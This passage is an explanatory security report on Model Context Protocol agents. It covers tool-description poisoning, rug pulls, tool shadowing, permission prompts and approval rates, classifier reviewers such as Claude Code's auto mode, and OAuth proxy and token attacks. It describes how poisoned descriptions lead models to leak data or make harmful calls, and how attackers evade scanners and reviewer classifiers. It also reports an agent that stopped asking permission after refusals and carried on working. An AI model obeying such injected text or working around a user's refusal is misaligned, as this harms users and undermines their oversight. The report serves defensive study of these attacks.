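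The low rates for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 show that a more capable model isn't necessarily more vulnerable. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the resistance they saw mainly to the models, which suggests that a developer's training choices matter a good deal. Recognizing an attack doesn't always prevent it, since Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

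Even the 0.4% comes from a fixed set of scenarios, whereas a real attacker can revise the text after each failure. The host also can't guarantee that a model will refuse, though it can enforce its own decision to withhold a call.

The choice of framework made little difference to attack success. Nine of the 12 frameworks had rates between 23% and 26%, and the differences among them were no larger than chance would explain. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects duplicate tool names, and AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it limits how tools are executed. Neither feature was designed to stop tool poisoning. Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five.

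### Tools that take another tool's place

Under the specification, tool names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers. If two servers both offer `search`, the host has to tell the two tools apart, for example by adding a prefix to each name. The host shouldn't base that prefix on the name a server gives itself, because another server can use the same one.

In *MCPXKIT*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a malicious tool that had the same name as a genuine one and a description presenting it as the replacement. The agent used the malicious tool in all ten runs of the main test, and in 80% to 100% of runs in a further test with four different tools. They conclude that agents choose tools by their descriptions and give little weight to what the tools actually do.

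The same toolkit covers 31 types of attack. Rug pulls and shadowing each succeeded in eight of ten runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Guo and colleagues don't name the model they used, so these figures are weak evidence about any particular product.

A prefix ensures that the host sends each call to the server the model selected, but the model can still select the wrong one because it still reads the false description. *MCP-38* lists biasing the model's choice in this way as one aim of poisoned descriptions, along with getting the model to ignore safety guidelines.

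### Seven clients compared

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) compared whole clients in November 2025 by connecting each one to a malicious server and trying four attacks: reading private files, logging the user's activity, creating a misleading link and running a remote script. It rated an outcome "partial" if the attack went ahead with warnings or limits.

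| Client | Model | Safe | Partial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | Several, on the default setting | 0 | 0 | 4 |

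Huang and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that the choice of client matters more than that of model, because the two clients with the fewest safe outcomes, Cursor and Langflow, also used different models from the rest. The clients that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar results, and much of their protection came from the model's refusals. These results fit better with Shaikh and Montaruli's finding that resistance comes mainly from the model.

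Some results do reflect the client's design. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a terminal, where the researchers found the attack couldn't disguise a link. Cline warned users about suspicious instructions and was the only client to display tool arguments prominently and in full. Five of the seven clients didn't check tool definitions for malicious text, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, checked only partially.

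The results apply to the versions tested, such as Cursor 1.6.45, and don't show how these products behave today.

### What a change notice tells the client

Under the July 2026 revision, a client has to subscribe to notices of changes to a server's tool list, and a server that has declared `listChanged` SHOULD send them. The notice doesn't specify what changed, so the client has to fetch the list again to find out.

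The server must also attach a cache lifetime, `ttlMs`, to the list. A value of 300,000 milliseconds suggests that the client can reuse the list for five minutes. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls the lifetime "a freshness hint, not a guarantee", and the server may change its tools before it expires.

Suppose a user approves a tool at 10:00, and the server changes its description at 10:02. Without a notice, the client can keep using the old description until 10:05, then fetches the new one when it next needs the list. A notice makes the client discard the old description immediately. The user isn't involved in either case. If the client doesn't compare the two versions, a notice may just bring the poisoned description into the context three minutes earlier.

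Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, writes that change notices are meant to refresh the cache, not to renew consent. Rashidi tested eight attacks under the older handshake, including a change after approval, and the protocol never required the client to ask the user again. The July 2026 revision doesn't add such a requirement. To protect users from rug pulls, a client has to detect changes itself.

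### Pinning a definition and asking again

Invariant Labs recommends **pinning**, which means recording the approved version of a tool definition and checking later versions against it. The client can do this with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. If the function is secure, an attacker can't feasibly write a different text with the same fingerprint.

1. When the user approves a tool, the client computes the hash of its definition and stores it with the server's identity.
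2. Each time the client fetches the list, it computes the hash again.
3. If the hashes match, the host gives the definition to the model.
4. If they differ, or if a tool is new, the host keeps the definition out of the context until the user has approved it.

The hash has to cover everything the model reads, including the descriptions of individual arguments. The client should also pin the server's general instructions, which reach the model separately. JSON fields can appear in any order, so the client has to put them in a standard order before hashing to avoid false alarms.

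Pinning would have caught the WhatsApp rug pull the second time the server started. A malicious server can't prevent this, because the client compares definitions it has already received. But if a definition is poisoned from the start, pinning only ensures that the model keeps receiving the same poisoned text.

Honest servers also change their definitions, for example to correct a mistake or add an argument. A hash doesn't show whether a change is harmless, so the client has to ask the user about every change or apply some other test. Showing the old and new versions side by side would help, since a new instruction about another server's tool should stand out. Frequent prompts about small wording changes would probably lead many users to approve changes without reading them. Pinning also depends on how the client stores approvals, and that storage can have flaws.

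### Showing and scanning the text

If hosts showed the full definition when asking for approval, a user could spot some attacks, including those in Invariant Labs' experiments. But the user would have to read every description from every server, and a well-written malicious instruction can look like a technical requirement. It is much easier to notice that a tool for adding numbers shouldn't mention email than to judge whether a database tool needs a certain file.

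The approval view also has to match what the model receives. Rashidi found that the protocol doesn't require this, and that the text of one of the eight attacks reached the model but was invisible in the approval view. Rashidi recommends that clients show the exact content they will deliver to the model. A client can enforce this in its own approval view, whatever the server sends.

Scanners search definitions for suspicious words or patterns, so nobody has to read each one. The published results suggest that they are only a partial defence:

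| Test | Attacks missed | Honest definitions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 25 of 45 | 9 of 125 |
| Rashidi | 4 of 8 | 0 of 25 |

Some of the 25 attacks that Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner missed weren't in a description, so that count makes the scanner look somewhat worse at checking descriptions than it is. False alarms could be the larger problem. If 10 of the 1,000 tools in a directory were poisoned, the scanner would wrongly flag about 71 of the other 990, at the false-alarm rate Shaikh and Montaruli measured. Most of its warnings would then be wrong, even if it caught all ten poisoned tools. An attacker can also reword the poisoned text until the scanner no longer flags it.

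### Well-formed lies

Clients can validate tool definitions and calls automatically, but this checks only their form. A client can confirm that an input schema is valid, that a call's arguments match it, and that the result matches the output schema if the tool has one. In Invariant Labs' first experiment, one of the tool's arguments accepted any text, so the call containing the private key was valid.

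Stricter schemas can help in some cases. If an honest addition tool accepts only two numbers, a misled model can't use it to pass on a file. But the server writes its own schema, so a malicious server can always include a text field. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the July 2026 revision also allows a wider range of schemas, which gives a client even less reason to treat an unusual schema as suspicious.

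Suppose the notes server's description says that `search_notes` only searches, but its code also sends each search phrase to an advertiser. The definition contains no instructions for a scanner to find, its schema is valid, and its hash never changes. The model does nothing unusual, since it calls the tool exactly as the user wants. A signature on the definition could prove who published it, but not that the description is true.

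A server can also become malicious without changing its tool definition. With a local server, the user can reduce this risk by pinning the version of the installed package as well as the definition, as Invariant Labs recommends. The reviewed code then stays in place, unless the package downloads more code when it runs. The operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time without changing the definition or its hash.

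## Permission prompts and approval by the user

The host can withhold a tool call regardless of the tool's definition, and a permission prompt lets the user decide whether it should. The user can judge only what the host will send, so the prompt for `search_notes` doesn't show that the notes server forwards search phrases to an advertiser.

### What MCP asks of hosts

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's tools page recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It also recommends that hosts ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show them a call's inputs before sending it, and log tool use. All of these are SHOULDs, and the protocol doesn't prescribe any form of dialog. The November 2025 version has the same wording on denying calls.

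The July page sets stricter rules for servers, which MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their output. A malicious server will ignore those rules, but an honest host would have obeyed a strict rule about prompts. The maintainers may have avoided requiring prompts so that agents could run with nobody present.

MCP has no message for approval. A `tools/call` request has no field to show whether a person agreed to it, so a server that needs this information has to request it from the user through elicitation.

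### Permission as a message in the Agent Client Protocol

In the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which connects coding agents to editors, the agent runs the tools and acts as the host for any MCP servers, but the editor controls the user interface. So when the agent wants the user's approval, it sends the editor a `session/request_permission` request.

In version 1 of ACP, every request had to refer to a tool call. A July 2026 proposal for version 2, by a developer who signs as benbrandt, separates the text of the prompt from a structured `subject`. For a shell command, the subject must include the exact command and the directory it will run in. A request might look like this:

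```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 5,
  "method": "session/request_permission",
  "params": {
    "sessionId": "garden-1",
    "title": "Remove old build files?",
    "subject": {
      "type": "command",
      "command": "rm -r build",
      "cwd": "/home/ana/projects/garden"
    },
    "options": [
      { "optionId": "a", "name": "Allow once", "kind": "allow_once" },
      { "optionId": "b", "name": "Always allow this command here", "kind": "allow_always" },
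      { "optionId": "c", "name": "Reject", "kind": "reject_once" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The editor returns the option the user chose, or `cancelled` if the user closed the prompt. According to the Agent Client Protocol's *Tool calls*, the agent must not go ahead after a cancellation or treat an unrecognised answer as approval.

These rules govern the answer to a permission request, but the agent doesn't have to make one. The editor may answer automatically, according to the user's settings. Rivet's *Approvals*, the documentation for a system that runs agents, describes a default policy called `allow_all` that resolves every request without showing it to anyone. The agent can't learn this from the opening handshake of the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), because the client capabilities the protocol lists cover terminal logins and elicitation but not permission requests.

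The editor can't enforce a refusal either, because the agent runs the commands itself and could be written to run them without asking. ACP's prompt can protect Ana from a misled model if the program around the model asks for permission and follows her answer.

### What a prompt covers and how long the answer lasts

A prompt is useful only if the right actions trigger it. In 2025, Cursor didn't ask for approval before its agent created certain sensitive MCP configuration files. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent write such a file, which would make Cursor run the attacker's code. The flaw, CVE-2025-54135, scored 8.6 out of 10 for severity. A host therefore has to treat changes to its own configuration as dangerous, even though they look like ordinary file edits.

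What the prompt displays matters too, as the hidden arguments in Invariant Labs' experiments showed. ACP recommends that editors show commands and paths in full and build the description from the `subject`. Editors should present the title as the agent's own text, since it could be misleading.

After the user agrees, the approval may cover far more than the action on the screen:

| Approval covers | What the user can check | What can change afterwards |
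|---|---|---|
| One call | Its exact arguments | Nothing, if the host sends what it displayed |
| A pattern of commands | One example | Everything the pattern leaves open |
| One tool | Its definition and one set of arguments | Later arguments, and the definition unless the host pins it |
| One server | Its launch command and current tools | Its tools and its code |
| A whole session | Nothing specific | Every call until the session ends |

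MCP lets the host decide what "always" covers, such as one tool, one command or one directory, and how long the decision lasts. In ACP, the agent decides this. It should state the scope in the option's label and keep to it. The editor shouldn't guess the scope from the option's kind, because `allow_always` means only that the agent will remember the choice.

Stored approvals need their own protection. The ACP library zeph-acp saves "always" decisions to a file so that they survive a restart. Its example rules allow commands that match `git`, deny those that match `rm` and require a prompt for other shell commands, with no expiry date. If an agent can edit a file like this, prompt injection could lead it to approve its own future actions.

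Refusals can also be one-time or lasting. In *ACP: add reject_always permission option*, a user on Cursor's forum complains that Cursor's command-line program offers `allow_always` but no lasting refusal. Users therefore have to reject an unwanted tool every time, though they can stop the prompts with one click by choosing `allow_always`.

Even a lasting refusal may cover only one way of doing something. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a developer describes refusing several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on with the work. The developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits. Salerno and colleagues recommend that hosts let users specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach.

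### An approval that outlived what the user approved

Projects in Cursor can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the commands that start them. When a user first opened a project with a new server, Cursor asked for approval. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied the answer to the server's name and didn't check whether the command had changed. The researchers, who work for the security company Check Point, describe the attack as follows:

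1. Someone with write access to a shared project adds a server with a harmless command.
2. A colleague opens the project and approves the server.
3. The attacker replaces the command but keeps the name.
4. Cursor runs the new command on the colleague's computer without a prompt, and does so again each time the colleague opens the project.

The attacker needs to be able to change the file, either in the shared project or on the victim's computer, but doesn't need prompt injection or a mistake by the model. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 and lists Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier as vulnerable. Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. When the researchers tested that version, any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, brought up a new prompt.

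The general remedy is to tie an approval to the content the user approved. A host can store a hash of the command and its arguments and check it before each launch, much as pinning does for tool definitions. For a single call, the host has to send exactly the arguments it displayed. ACP recommends that the agent ask again if the command changes, or if a name in it now points to a different target.

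The hash covers only the text of the command, so an attacker can change a script that the command runs without changing the hash. A host could include the script's contents in the hash, but it would then prompt the user more often.

### What approval rates can show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users click without reading.

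A high approval rate is weak evidence that users approve permission prompts without reading them. Suppose 2 in every 100 requests are bad. A user who reads every request and refuses only the bad ones approves 98% of them, and a user who reads none approves 100%. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know which requests were bad and count how many of those the user refused.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Users therefore don't accept everything they are shown, but they may reject a plan because it is clumsy, so the rejection rate doesn't measure their attention to danger.

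In a more direct test described in the same post, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

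Testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than they would be on their own computers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing prompts with an automatic reviewer. Still, the refusal rate was so low that it would be worrying even if real users refused several times as often.

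People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Those who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Only 7 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport.

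Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Yan described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, while Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which concerned overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt in a session, perhaps after dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to daily work with a coding agent.

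Surveys suggest that many developers know they don't read every permission request carefully. Of the 115 practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About three-quarters take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98.1% are more willing to grant read-only access. This helps prevent accidental damage but not theft, because an agent can read Ana's private key without changing anything on her computer.

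*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the seven types of action, developers were most likely to approve access to the internet, outside services or connected tools without close review (36%), a category that includes calls to MCP servers. They were least likely to do this for reading secrets (21%).

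Developers who knew about the risks didn't seem to review requests more carefully. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues found a similar association after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents. They don't treat it as causal, and their sample doesn't represent developers in general, but the finding gives little support to the idea that warnings alone will make people read prompts.

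### Allow lists and rules by risk

The simplest way to reduce prompts is an **allow list**, a set of actions that the host permits without asking. The host can apply the list exactly, whatever the model or the server does, but the protection depends on how narrow the entries are. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written an allow rule for shell commands. It counts 5% that allow any command and another 43% that allow an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so allowing one is almost equivalent to allowing any command.

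Users can also set rules based on the consequences of an action. Yan gave a third group of participants four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information) and asked them to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions.

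The rules group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, and a person had explicitly approved most of what got through. When a prompt about overreach appeared, this group approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's experiment can't establish this. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

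A host can't apply such rules until it knows which category a tool belongs to. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their names, descriptions and schemas. With a "never" rule, it let through 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. Yan used honest descriptions, but a malicious server could write one to mislead the classifier.

Another approach is to predict whether the user would approve a request. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a user study meant to support such predictions. Salerno and colleagues point out that people also approve requests because they are tired or in a hurry, which is a problem for any system that learns from past approvals. A system that treats those approvals as preferences would learn to approve too much.

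Sandboxes reduce prompts because the host doesn't have to ask about an action that can't reach anything important. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure measures interruptions, not harm. The built-in sandbox also doesn't cover local MCP servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic favors relying more on fixed limits on files, networks and execution than on prompts.

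### A second model as the reviewer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control, especially between the academic and commercial systems. Commercial developers have since moved further towards letting a model decide what to permit. Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, except where users or administrators had fixed another setting.

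Auto mode handles an action in one of three ways:

1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions that match the user's narrower allow rules. It ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo with version control.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, including shell commands and calls to external tools. A quick check clears most of these actions. If that check raises an alarm, the model reasons about the action at greater length before deciding.

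The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and hostile text in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. The missing information also means the classifier often can't determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

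When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. The published error rates vary a good deal with the test:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's classifier | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% | – |
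| Claude Code's classifier | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Claude Code's classifier | Dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | – |
| Human testers | The same commands | 86.4% | – |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite a project's shared history.

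In the tester study, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so the prompt added almost nothing when users were inattentive. Careful users might catch much more, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

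Anthropic's evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

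*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a similar feature for OpenAI's Codex in April. Codex stays in its sandbox, and a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond it. According to the paper, the sandbox and its limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. Claw Times, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that the reviewer approves 99.1% of such requests and catches 90.3% of actions in which the agent oversteps. Its approval rate is higher than that of Claude Code's users, which again shows that an approval rate is a poor measure of the quality of review.

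Both products were also included in a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The models themselves resisted almost every attempt, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review, though the sandbox may account for part of that drop.

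A model doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's study its performance did not change with the length of the session. But it can make the same mistake for everyone, so an attacker who finds wording that gets past one user's classifier can try it on every other user of the product. The attacker can also test attacks on a copy first. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, found successful attacks on auto mode in a two-week trial. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings.

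## Access tokens and the confused deputy

A remote server can't rely on permission prompts or automatic reviewers, because they run on the user's side of the connection and anyone can write a client that sends well-formed calls without them. The server needs its own evidence that a caller may act for a particular person, and it often gets this from an **access token**, a string that the client attaches to each request. But even a server that checks tokens can apply the authority one person granted to a request from someone else, which is a form of the confused deputy problem.

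### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains the problem through an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler could write debugging output to any file the user named. It also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

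The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the user didn't. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler used the user's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply to a given file.

Checking the file name wouldn't have been a good fix, because some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory and the compiler's code would have needed a list of every sensitive file in it. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

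Hardy's remedy was the capability in its older sense, a reference to a resource that includes the right to use it. The user would give the compiler such a reference to the output file instead of a name, so a user with no access to the billing file would have no reference to give. An MCP server handling a `read_file` call works more like Tymshare's compiler, since it receives a path as plain text and opens the file with its own access rights.

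### How a client gets a token

MCP's rules for remote servers build on OAuth, the standard behind the calendar login described earlier. Suppose Ana's chat program connects to a notes server that runs on another company's computers. Under the July 2026 revision, the login works as follows.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a document about itself. It should also list the scopes the client needs. A **scope** is a named permission, such as `notes:read`.
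2. The document names the **authorization server**, the service that handles logins and issues tokens. The notes server's operator may run it or use another company's.
3. The client opens Ana's browser at the authorization server. The link contains the client's ID, the scopes it wants, the server it wants to use and a redirect URI, which is the address the browser should go to afterwards.
4. Ana logs in. A **consent** screen shows which client is asking and what it wants to do, and she approves.
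5. The authorization server sends her browser to the redirect URI with an authorization code.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every request from then on.

A technique called PKCE is meant to stop anyone who intercepts the code in step 5 from using it. Before opening the browser, the client makes up a secret and sends the authorization server only a value computed from it. The client reveals the secret in step 6, which shows that the same client started the login.

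Some tokens are random strings that the server has to look up. Others contain signed data that the server can read, such as this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://notes.example.com/mcp",
  "client_id": "https://chat.example.com/client.json",
  "scope": "notes:read",
  "exp": 1785312000
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the issuer, `sub` identifies the user, and `exp` gives the time the token expires. The **audience**, `aud`, is the server the token is for.

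Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. HTTP implementations that support authorization SHOULD follow the document's rules, while local servers on stdio should take their credentials from the environment they run in. If a user puts an API key in a local server's settings, none of the protections below apply to that key.

### The proxy attack

Many MCP servers sit in front of a service that already has an authorization server. That authorization server often accepts only clients that a developer has registered by hand, which is impractical when any MCP client might connect. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of 660 authorization servers supported dynamic client registration, which lets a client register itself and receive an ID automatically.

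Developers get around this by registering the MCP server once with the existing service and having the server handle MCP clients' logins itself. The server then acts as a proxy, issuing its own tokens to MCP clients and separately holding tokens for the existing service.

The Model Context Protocol security guidance describes an attack on such proxies that requires four conditions:

- The proxy uses the same client ID with the other service's authorization server, whichever MCP client started the login.
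- The proxy lets MCP clients register themselves.
- The other authorization server stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval.
- The proxy doesn't get the user's consent for each MCP client before it passes the login on.

Suppose Ana uses a calendar server that is a proxy for a calendar company. The attack goes as follows.

1. Ana connects her chat program to the calendar server and approves the access on the calendar company's consent screen. The company stores a cookie that records her approval of the proxy.
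2. An attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives an address under the attacker's control as the redirect URI.
3. The attacker sends Ana a link that starts a login for this new client, and she clicks it.
4. The calendar company receives the proxy's usual client ID along with Ana's cookie, so it skips the consent screen.
5. The proxy finishes the login and sends an authorization code to the attacker's address.
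6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the calendar server as Ana.

The calendar company skips the screen because Ana has already approved the proxy, and nothing in the request shows that a different client started it. The proxy then applies the approval she gave for her chat program to the attacker's client. PKCE doesn't help because the attacker started the login and so has the secret. The permission prompts in Ana's chat program don't help either, since the attacker makes calls from a different client.

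### Consent for each client

The guidance requires a proxy to record which clients each user has approved, and to check that record before sending the browser on to the other company. If the client isn't in the record, the proxy must show its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and the redirect URI. In the example, Ana would see an unfamiliar client and address before the calendar company received anything. She might still approve without reading, but the attacker could no longer rely on an approval she gave to another program.

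Besides showing a consent page, the proxy has to check that the same browser gave the approval and finished the login. Obsidian Security found that without this check, an attacker could approve the page in their own browser and then send the victim a link to the rest of the login. The guidance requires the proxy to store a random value in the browser only after the user approves, and to reject a login that comes back without a matching value.

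Obsidian Security found flaws of this kind in servers run by several well-known organizations and reported them in July and August 2025. The vendors fixed them by late September. On a server run by the payments company Square, a single click could have given an attacker access to a merchant's transaction history and bank account details. Square's first fix restricted the redirect URIs that new clients could register, but the attack still worked with clients that had registered earlier.

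FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, had related flaws. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) describes a possible account takeover when a server used a login provider without dynamic registration, such as Microsoft's Entra ID. OSV's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) describes a later case involving GitHub, which skips its consent page for clients a user has already authorized. FastMCP's proxy didn't properly check for the user's consent when GitHub returned the authorization code. FastMCP 3.2.0 fixed this flaw, which had a severity score of 8.2 out of 10.

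Per-client consent protects Ana from a malicious client because the proxy can refuse to continue the login. It doesn't protect her from a careless or malicious proxy, since neither she nor the calendar company can see whether the proxy keeps its clients' approvals separate.

### Which rule addresses which fault

The proxy attack is only one way for a code or token to end up serving the wrong party. The July 2026 revision has rules against several others:

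| Fault | Rule | Party that can check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intercepts an authorization code | The client proves that it started the login (PKCE) | Authorization server |
| A login sends the code to an attacker's address | The redirect URI must exactly match a registered one | Authorization server |
| A client sends one authorization server's code to another | The client compares the issuer's name with its record | Client |
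| A server accepts a token meant for a different server | The server must be the token's audience | MCP server |
| A server forwards a client's token to another service | The server must get a separate token for that service | The other service |
| A stolen token gives access to far more than its user needed | The client starts with few scopes and requests more later | Authorization server and MCP server |

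All of these are absolute requirements except the advice on scopes, which is a SHOULD. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that the July changes apply established OAuth practice and introduce no fundamentally new concepts. They need to be stated explicitly for MCP because one client may deal with many servers and authorization servers run by different organizations.

### Tokens meant for another server

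Whoever holds an ordinary access token can use it. Suppose Ana's employer runs one authorization server for both the notes server and a weather server, and the weather server's operator is dishonest. The operator receives her weather token each time she asks for a forecast. If the notes server accepts any valid token from the authorization server, the operator can use that token to read her notes.

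Audience binding prevents this. The client must name the intended server in a `resource` parameter when it requests the token, and the notes server must reject tokens that weren't issued for it. The notes server makes this check itself, so a malicious weather server can't bypass it.

The audience check depends on the authorization server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, the `resource` parameter binds a token to its audience only if the authorization server supports the parameter. Clients must send it anyway. If a token doesn't name the notes server as its audience, the notes server must verify in another way that it is the intended recipient, or refuse the token. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026) describes a failure in FastMCP's proxy, which issued tokens for a general base address instead of the server the client had named, so a client's token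 could work on more than one server.

**Token passthrough** occurs when a server accepts a token that wasn't issued for it and forwards it to another service. It is tempting for a developer because the server then doesn't need tokens of its own. The Model Context Protocol guidance gives several reasons for banning it:

- Clients can get around the server's limits on the number of requests, or other controls that depend on the token's audience.
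- The other service's logs may attribute requests to the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
- Someone with a stolen token can use the server as a relay to extract data.

In one production server that Obsidian Security examined, the token contained the user's name and an access key for the company's own systems. Anyone who stole the token could access those systems directly, without going through the MCP server.

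Ana's client can't enforce the ban on forwarding tokens because it can't observe what a server does with a token after receiving it. The service that receives a forwarded token can enforce the ban if it checks the token's audience.

### Requesting more scopes when needed

Suppose Ana's token has only the scope `notes:read`, and she asks her assistant to correct a note. The server should refuse the call with an `insufficient_scope` error that lists the scope it needs, `notes:write`. The client then sends Ana back to the authorization server to approve the new scope, and repeats the call with the new token. This process is called **step-up authorization**, and the Model Context Protocol changelog lists it as an addition in the November 2025 revision.

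Starting with few scopes limits the damage if someone steals the token, for instance from a log file, or if the model is misled. If the model tries to delete a note while the token covers only reading, the server can refuse, whatever permission settings Ana has chosen in her chat program.

Two of MCP's rules tend to make tokens broader than this. If a server's first refusal lists no scopes, the client should request every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic functions, but MCP's guidance lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. When a client steps up, it should also request its earlier scopes again so that it doesn't lose them. Ana's new token therefore covers both reading and writing, even after she has corrected the note, unless the authorization server grants less or someone revokes the access.

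The guidance also warns against treating a scope as sufficient permission. A token with the `notes:write` scope shows that the client may change notes on Ana's behalf, but the server still has to check whether Ana may change the note in the request.

### Checking who issued a code

In a **mix-up attack**, an attacker runs one of the authorization servers that a client uses and tries to get the client to send that server a code issued by an honest one. PKCE doesn't prevent this because the client sends its PKCE secret along with the code.

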